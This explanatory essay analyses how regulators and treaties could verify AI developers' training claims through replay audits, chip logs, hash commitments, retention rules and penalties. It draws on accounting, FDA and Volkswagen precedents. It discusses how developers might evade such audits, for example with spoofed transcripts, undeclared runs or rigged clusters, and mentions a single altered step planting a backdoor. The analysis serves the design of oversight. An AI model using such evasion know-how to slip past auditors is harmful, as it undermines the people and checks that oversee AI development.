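The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, has called for a committee vote. Testing requirements would give regulators better evidence of what a model does, but wouldn't by themselves require a developer to keep evidence of how it trained the model.

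In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin lists whistleblower protection, incident reporting to Congress and emergency shutdown mechanisms among the measures that might attract such majorities.

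### California's November recommendations

In the United States, a stronger audit duty is most likely to come from California. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the four ideas that Newsom's order asked a group of experts to consider, including placing verification organisations inside AI companies and having them check the safety documents that companies file with the state.

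The resulting report, published in mid-November, goes further. It proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

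Existing American laws don't provide for an outside verifier during training, while the record that replay depends on is still being made. A verifier could collect hashes as the run proceeded and supply the random numbers that set the order of the data. But access to a model doesn't necessarily include its training data or checkpoints, so the legislation would have to name them.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two more recommendations about computing power. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. A transcript of one model's training couldn't confirm that figure, because the figure covers work across the whole company. The state would also help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud, with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. If CalCompute had the right chips,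 auditors could conceivably replay training there without depending on the developer's machines, though the recommendations present CalCompute as a way to broaden access to AI.

Newsom's AI safety recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

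### Precedents in accounting and drug regulation

Auditors already repeat work that their clients have done. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing rules for listed companies, calls this reperformance. For example, if a company's staff compare every invoice with a purchase order before paying it, the auditor makes the same comparison for a sample of invoices. In its standard on internal controls, the board ranks reperformance as stronger evidence than asking staff, watching them work or inspecting documents.

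Reperformance depends on other legal duties. Listed companies must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Their auditors must keep audit files for seven years, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Auditors judge errors by materiality, meaning whether they are large enough to matter to a reasonable investor, so one wrong invoice doesn't make a set of accounts false.

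Replay won't find an undeclared training run, just as re-checking recorded invoices won't find a payment that nobody recorded. To address this gap, accountants ask banks and customers to confirm balances directly. An AI auditor could similarly ask cloud companies for billing records.

Although drug regulators can't repeat a clinical trial, they can rerun the analysis of its data. A company that seeks approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) submits data on individual patients in standard formats, and the agency expects the programs that produced the main results. FDA statisticians can then recalculate those results and try other methods. Inspectors visit trial sites and compare the submitted data with the patients' medical records, because a correct calculation on invented data would still give a false result.

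The company has to keep its trial records for two years after approval and let the FDA inspect and copy them. It is also expected to fix its analysis plan before anyone learns which patients received the drug, so that it can't pick the analysis with the most favourable result. In replay, a commitment made before the auditor draws a challenge serves a similar purpose. European practice has been less demanding. The European Medicines Agency long assessed most applications without the raw patient data, and in 2022 it started a pilot to find out how useful such data would be.

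The FDA's strongest advantage is that a company can't sell a new drug without approval, so an applicant with missing data hurts its own chances of approval. AI developers don't need approval before releasing a model in the EU or the United States. A law could partly make up for this by attaching a consequence to a missing transcript. For example, it could treat a model without one as having exceeded the compute threshold unless the developer proves otherwise.

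### What a replay law would have to add

A retention duty has to begin before training does, since nobody can recover a checkpoint that the developer never saved. The Commission already expects developers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run, and that estimate could trigger the duty. The trigger would have to be lower than the legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the EU, to cover developers who declare slightly less than that. It could perhaps be 5 × 10^24.

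The law would also have to say how long developers must keep transcripts. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a developer deleted a transcript after two years, the Commission could therefore still impose a fine long after the transcript was gone.

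Keeping petabytes of checkpoints for ten years would be expensive. If the run was exactly repeatable, a law could let the developer delete some of the checkpoints after a year, keeping all the hashes but only one full checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. A developer that had saved one every 100 steps would then need only a tenth of the storage.

Hash commitments would be much less of a burden. A thousand 256-bit hashes take up 32 kilobytes and reveal nothing useful about the model, so a developer could send them to the regulator every week. No current law requires them, so a developer under investigation could write a false transcript after the fact.

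The auditor then needs somewhere secure to work. The developer's data centre would have the right chips and software, and the training data would never leave the building, but the developer would control the machines. The auditor could trust machines on the regulator's premises, but a thief who broke in might get the model and the means of making it. As a compromise, the auditor could wipe an isolated part of the developer's cluster, install its own software there and guard it during the replay.

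The Commission is building its own secure environments to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Auditors could replay training runs there if the environments had enough chips, at least 150 H100s for a trillion-weight model. The implementing regulation already requires outside experts to maintain security protocols and keep business secrets confidential, and the same rules could apply to these auditors.

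The law also needs a standard for mismatches, because a failed replay does not prove an offence. In *SciCheck*, 3% of honest image-recognition runs failed. At that rate, a regulator that audited 40 honest developers would have a 70% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Requiring an exact match on identical hardware would avoid most such errors, but faulty chips and software bugs could still cause mismatches. The regulator should therefore set the tolerance in advance, test it on honest runs and repeat any failed segment on different machines of the same type.

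If the mismatch persists, the regulator still has to connect it to a legal duty. A skipped update that changed total compute by 0.001% would rarely affect whether a model crosses a compute threshold, but a single altered step could be serious if it planted a backdoor. The law could borrow the accounting concept of materiality, defined separately for each kind of claim. The developer's state of mind also matters, since the AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

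Finally, the developer must be able to contest the result. The EU has most of the necessary procedure. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, and *Article 101* lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A dispute about replay would be somewhat difficult to handle under these rules. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP on 150 H100s would take about 19 days at 40% utilisation, which is nearly all of the minimum reply period, although the Commission can allow more time. The developer would also need the random numbers behind the challenge, the auditor's software settings and the weights that the replay produced. The right to see the file excludes the Commission's internal documents, so the law should state that these numbers,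 settings and weights count as evidence. The developer could then re-run the disputed segment and show where the auditor went wrong.

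## How domestic oversight and treaty verification differ in the trust they need

A company that disputes a replay can take the regulator to court. Rival states rarely accept a court above them both, so each needs evidence it can check itself. In 2023, Shavit designed a single framework for domestic oversight, where a government checks companies within its borders, and international oversight, where governments or an international body check companies and governments in several countries. He models the developer as a covert adversary in both, but wants the system to withstand government hackers, who have far more resources than most companies could use against their own regulator.

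### Chip logs, transcripts and a directory of chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights. In Shavit's framework, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) pauses the work at random moments, copies that share to storage and saves a hash of it where the owner can't alter it. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

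Inspectors later choose some chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for a training transcript that accounts for each hash. They replay the training to test whether the declared data and settings produce the logged weights. If they do, the inspectors can check whether the run broke any rule. If the developer can't produce a transcript for a hash, the inspectors have evidence of undeclared training.

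The inspectors also need to know which chips exist, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that nobody samples. Shavit proposes tracking every AI chip from the factory to its final owner and recording the owner in a shared directory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips.

Inspectors need to visit only a sample. Suppose a run uses a share b of a company's chips for T days, and each chip saves f snapshots a day on average. A chip in the run then holds at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−fT). For a probability P of finding such a chip, the inspectors have to sample

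s = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − b(1 − e^(−fT)))

chips. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 30 days on about 3,860 of them at peak speed. The inspectors would need to sample about 62 chips for a 90% chance of finding one with a snapshot from that period. Snapshots from before a run passes the legal limit prove nothing, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit.

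A treaty would need far more inspections than domestic oversight. Shavit estimated that catching a run of this size anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, which would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Treaty inspectors would have to cover the whole world because a government could order many companies to lend a few chips each to a secret run, leaving little to find at any one company. Competing companies have much less reason to lend each other chips for this purpose.

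### What a national regulator could leave out

A national regulator could do without the physical inspections. Shavit thinks remote reports from the chips might be enough to deter most developers. He adds inspections because a skilled attacker with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but doing so usually leaves visible damage.

A domestic regulator could probably do without the chip logs too. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first, so the system could rule out violations only on the chips that owners let inspectors monitor. A regulator that can demand records for all of a company's chips doesn't have to accept this gap.

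No single government could track the worldwide chip supply, and Shavit assigns that task to an international consortium. A national regulator could make do with sales records from chip suppliers and a register of large clusters on its territory.

A domestic regulator can't do without the training transcripts, since an auditor would have nothing to replay. But without chip logs, the regulator has no physical evidence connecting a transcript to the machines that ran the training, and has to rely on billing records and employees' testimony.

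### What a treaty would demand

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared facility.

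American and Chinese inspectors would be present wherever a run needed approval, and either country's inspectors could refuse it. The draft lists re-running declared workloads as one way to check how operators use their chips, alongside cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and controls built into the chips. If the available methods couldn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

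A national regulator enforcing the EU threshold could ignore clusters much larger than the treaty's limit. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 800 H100s, 50 times that limit, to reach 10^25 FLOP within a year.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* places the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what they bring to it. It rates the feasibility of partial re-running as medium and expects development to take one to five years. It assumes that governments may spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, so safeguards should aim to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long.

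The report also points out that access can replace technology, since an inspector who can read all the code running on a set of chips doesn't need a sophisticated method to infer what the chips are doing. Rival states will seldom allow such access, but a domestic law can require it. The report leaves a detailed study of domestic regulation, where adversaries are less capable, to future work, so the case for lighter domestic verification rests more on reasoning than on tested designs.

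### Records, people and machines

A regulator can require companies to keep records and can seek civil or criminal penalties for falsifying them. It can also question employees under oath, if the law allows, and compare their answers with the records. A treaty inspector has only the access that the other government agreed to, and that government can withdraw it.

However, domestic law can also make it harder for a regulator to keep its tests secret. Shavit suggests that verifiers build up a secret collection of tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its methods secret, because a developer can't fake a record to pass tests it doesn't know about. A regulator that fines a company may have to explain its evidence in court, and other developers would then learn how the test works.

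Employees are probably the regulator's best source of information about undeclared runs. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An employee who reports a company can ask the state for protection, but someone who reveals a government's treaty violation may face prosecution by that government.

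The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The first senior scientist to expose it to the West did not defect until 1989. Companies can also discourage whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have done so. But unlike a state, a company can't close the border or imprison its staff.

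Trust in the hardware also differs. Under a treaty, each state must consider that the other may have planted a weakness in the chips or persuaded the chipmaker to sign altered firmware. A regulator auditing a company that trains on Nvidia chips can buy the same chips and has little reason to suspect that Nvidia would help the company cheat. Google is a harder case because it trains its Gemini models on chips it designs. An exact replay would require Google's hardware and software, so the regulator might want to repeat some calculations on other chips and accept small differences in the results.

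A treaty has the most difficulty with hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. To find smaller ones, the treaty would rely on each country's police, financial records and reporting laws. They acknowledge that this may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own search. A company that hides chips from its regulator does not control the investigation, and its suppliers, landlord and electricity company can all give evidence.

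### When a penalty deters cheating

A regulator doesn't have to catch every violation if the penalty is large enough to make cheating a bad bet. Let G be the company's gain from cheating, F the penalty and p the chance that the company incurs it. Assume that a company that gets caught pays the penalty and loses the gain. On average, cheating then earns

(1 − p)G − pF,

which is negative when

p > G/(F + G).

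Suppose that a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €50 million by falsifying a training record. If caught, it would forfeit the saving and pay a fine of €600 million, the maximum under the AI Act. Falsifying the record would then lose money on average if the chance of being caught exceeded 50/650, or about 7.7%.

This target is much easier to meet than the 95% chance of detection used in earlier examples. If 1% of a run's segments are false, the auditor needs only eight random draws instead of 299.

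That calculation assumes that the regulator audits every developer and always imposes the full fine. In practice, p is the product of several probabilities. If the regulator audits one developer in four, replay exposes 80% of the false records it examines, and half of those cases end in a fine, then p is 10%. This is still above the 7.7% threshold for the maximum fine, but if the company expects to pay only €100 million, p has to exceed 33%.

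| Company | Gain from cheating | Penalty it expects to pay | Chance of a penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company facing the maximum fine | €50 million | €600 million | 7.7% |
| The same company expecting a smaller fine | €50 million | €100 million | 33% |
| Start-up that can pay only €5 million | €50 million | €5 million | 91% |
| Large company expecting to win a major market | €5.4 billion | €600 million | 90% |

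Two kinds of company would be very hard to deter with fines. A start-up can't pay more than it has, and a company that believes one model will decide its future may treat the fine as a business cost. Regulators can strengthen deterrence by withdrawing the model from sale or prosecuting the managers responsible. Prosecution matters because a manager who earns a bonus this year may have left before the company pays a fine. Penalties do less to prevent errors that nobody at the company has noticed, such as the grader leaks at Anthropic and OpenAI.

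A treaty can't rely on this calculation. No court can reliably collect a fine from a major power, so F consists of sanctions, retaliation or the collapse of the agreement. The cheating state may doubt that the other parties will act. G could be a lasting military advantage. If a government values that advantage at ten times the likely penalty, p has to exceed 91% to deter cheating.

The other states in a treaty also have more to lose from a single missed violation than a domestic regulator does. A regulator can tolerate an occasional false declaration if most companies are honest, and can punish the offender later. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a system that they believe could cause human extinction, which no later penalty could undo. Their treaty therefore needs a high chance of detecting a forbidden run before it finishes, even if a lower chance would deter most governments.

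### Where to run the replay

The developer and the regulator each have to trust something at any site they choose for a replay.

| Site | What the developer has to trust | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cluster, under supervision | Visiting auditors will not copy secrets | Nobody has rigged the chips, firmware or network |
| Accredited auditor's cluster | The auditor's security, and its discretion when it works for competitors | The auditor's competence and independence |
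| Government facility | The government will protect the material and use it only for the audit | Its own staff and equipment suppliers |
| Jointly guarded facility under a treaty | Only the verdict will leave the building | The other state has not tampered with the machines |

In Shavit's proposal for a jointly guarded facility, the developer first hands over only hashes of the data, settings and checkpoints. Later it brings the files themselves to a cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, replays the chosen segments and reports only whether the developer passed. A failure leads to an investigation. Shavit suggests building one such cluster for each type of training chip to avoid compatibility problems.

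A national regulator could copy this arrangement, but it would give up the advantage of having someone read the training code, who might spot that it loads weights prepared in advance. Governments already let officials see trade secrets under a legal duty of confidentiality, and a company can sue if they leak them. Rival states have no comparable remedy against each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that in some futures, governments could guard model weights and designs as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

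Companies still have good reasons to worry about theft from a government facility. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Auditors could also use AI tools to analyse or summarise files that are too sensitive for a person to see.

If the auditor uses the developer's cluster, the main danger is that the machine has been rigged to return the recorded weights instead of recomputing them. The auditor could bring a small computer to check parts of the work. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and Freivalds' algorithm can check one without repeating it. To test whether C = AB, the auditor picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications instead of 10^12. The auditor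 would have to allow for rounding, so small errors could go undetected, but the test would probably catch a machine that invented its intermediate results.

For routine audits, the developer's cluster is probably still the best place to re-execute training, since rigging it would require help from engineers who might reveal it. A regulator that already suspects fraud should move the re-execution to machines it controls.

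### How much assurance a replay adds

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

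AAL-1 reflects current best practice, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which the paper sets as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

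The paper's summary doesn't assign replay to a level, but a sampled replay would fit best within an AAL-2 audit if it ran on the developer's machines and used a record the developer assembled after training. It would test one of the developer's statements directly, but the auditor would still have to trust the developer's equipment and its account of which runs took place. An audit closer to AAL-3 might require hashes collected during training, machines the auditor controls, and records covering most of the developer's chips.

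An AAL-4 audit must rule out significant deception, which is roughly what rival states would need from a treaty. Replaying training runs can't meet that standard alone, because a developer might have spoofed the transcript or left out a run. A national regulator can use AAL-2 findings, which give less assurance, because it can back them up with investigations and penalties.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audit findings can become outdated within days as companies change their systems. A replay result lasts longer in one respect, because the history of a finished training run doesn't change. But the regulator would have to check again that customers are still using the model that run produced.

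### Auditors who depend on their clients

Lighter domestic verification assumes that the auditor wants to find violations. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for strictness may lose business. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and for a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

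Evidence from pollution control suggests that such changes can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated by other inspectors. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

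Replay suits this kind of repeat check because, if it is exact, a second auditor can rerun a few of the same segments and should get identical results. The regulator could therefore catch an auditor who fabricated a passing result. Using a public source of random numbers to select the segments would also keep the auditor from choosing convenient ones. Neither measure would help if the auditor overlooked signs of an undeclared run, because finding them depends on how hard the auditor looks.

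### What Volkswagen's cheating shows about domestic oversight

Volkswagen, a company with valuable assets and heavy legal obligations, deceived regulators in several countries for years. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars sold in the United States emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

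US law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars in the regulators' first complaint. The people responsible either thought they were very unlikely to be caught or didn't expect to bear the cost themselves. A regulator therefore has to make developers believe that it will catch them, for example by auditing them and publishing the results.

Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because its software detected when a test was under way. A replay audit is harder to evade this way because the developer seals its record before anyone chooses which segments to check. But the developer still knows which run it has declared, so it could follow the rules in that run and do the forbidden training elsewhere.

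Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring Volkswagen cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Billing records and staff interviews could similarly reveal discrepancies in an AI audit, because they cover activity that the developer didn't present for inspection. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in 2015, after US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models, a power that AI regulators generally lack.

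### Developers abroad

Oversight is also harder for the EU because the largest AI developers are American and do much of their training outside Europe. The European Commission can fine these companies, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American consent. The US government might also object to a training transcript leaving the country. In January 2025, it issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, then dropped them in May before companies had to comply.

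Access to customers gives the Commission some leverage. It can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, which could cost a large company more than a fine. The United States has used this kind of leverage in accounting. For more than a decade, China didn't let the US accounting board fully inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In a 2020 law, Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares, and in 2022 the board's inspectors, working in Hong Kong, gained full access to the auditors' files.

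The Commission could make a similar offer. A foreign developer could let an auditor accredited by the Commission replay segments of the training run in the developer's own country, so the weights and data would stay there. Commission staff would watch, and the segments would be picked using a public source of random numbers. This wouldn't work with a company that releases its weights for free download and has no staff, assets or paying customers in the EU. The Commission would have little to take away from it, so F would be close to zero.

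### Governments that protect or run the developer

A government may also be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion. In December 2016, the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for failing to penalise Volkswagen under their own laws. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, but American regulators had already forced it to admit cheating on emissions tests. Oversight by several jurisdictions makes it harder for one government to protect a company, if each jurisdiction can obtain the records.

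If a government runs an AI project itself, the regulator and the developer belong to the same state. A fine would only move public money from one office to another, secrecy laws could keep auditors out, and employees who spoke up might face prosecution. The AI Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects governments to be involved in major future AI projects, so this gap in oversight could eventually include some of the most capable models.

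Governments have sometimes set up separate bodies to inspect their own secret work. In 1988, the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The board's staff can enter the sites and see classified material, but the board can only make recommendations. A similar body with its own chips could replay a government's training runs and report the results to legislators. Other countries would have little reason to trust that body's findings, so they would need the kind of verification that treaty proposals describe.
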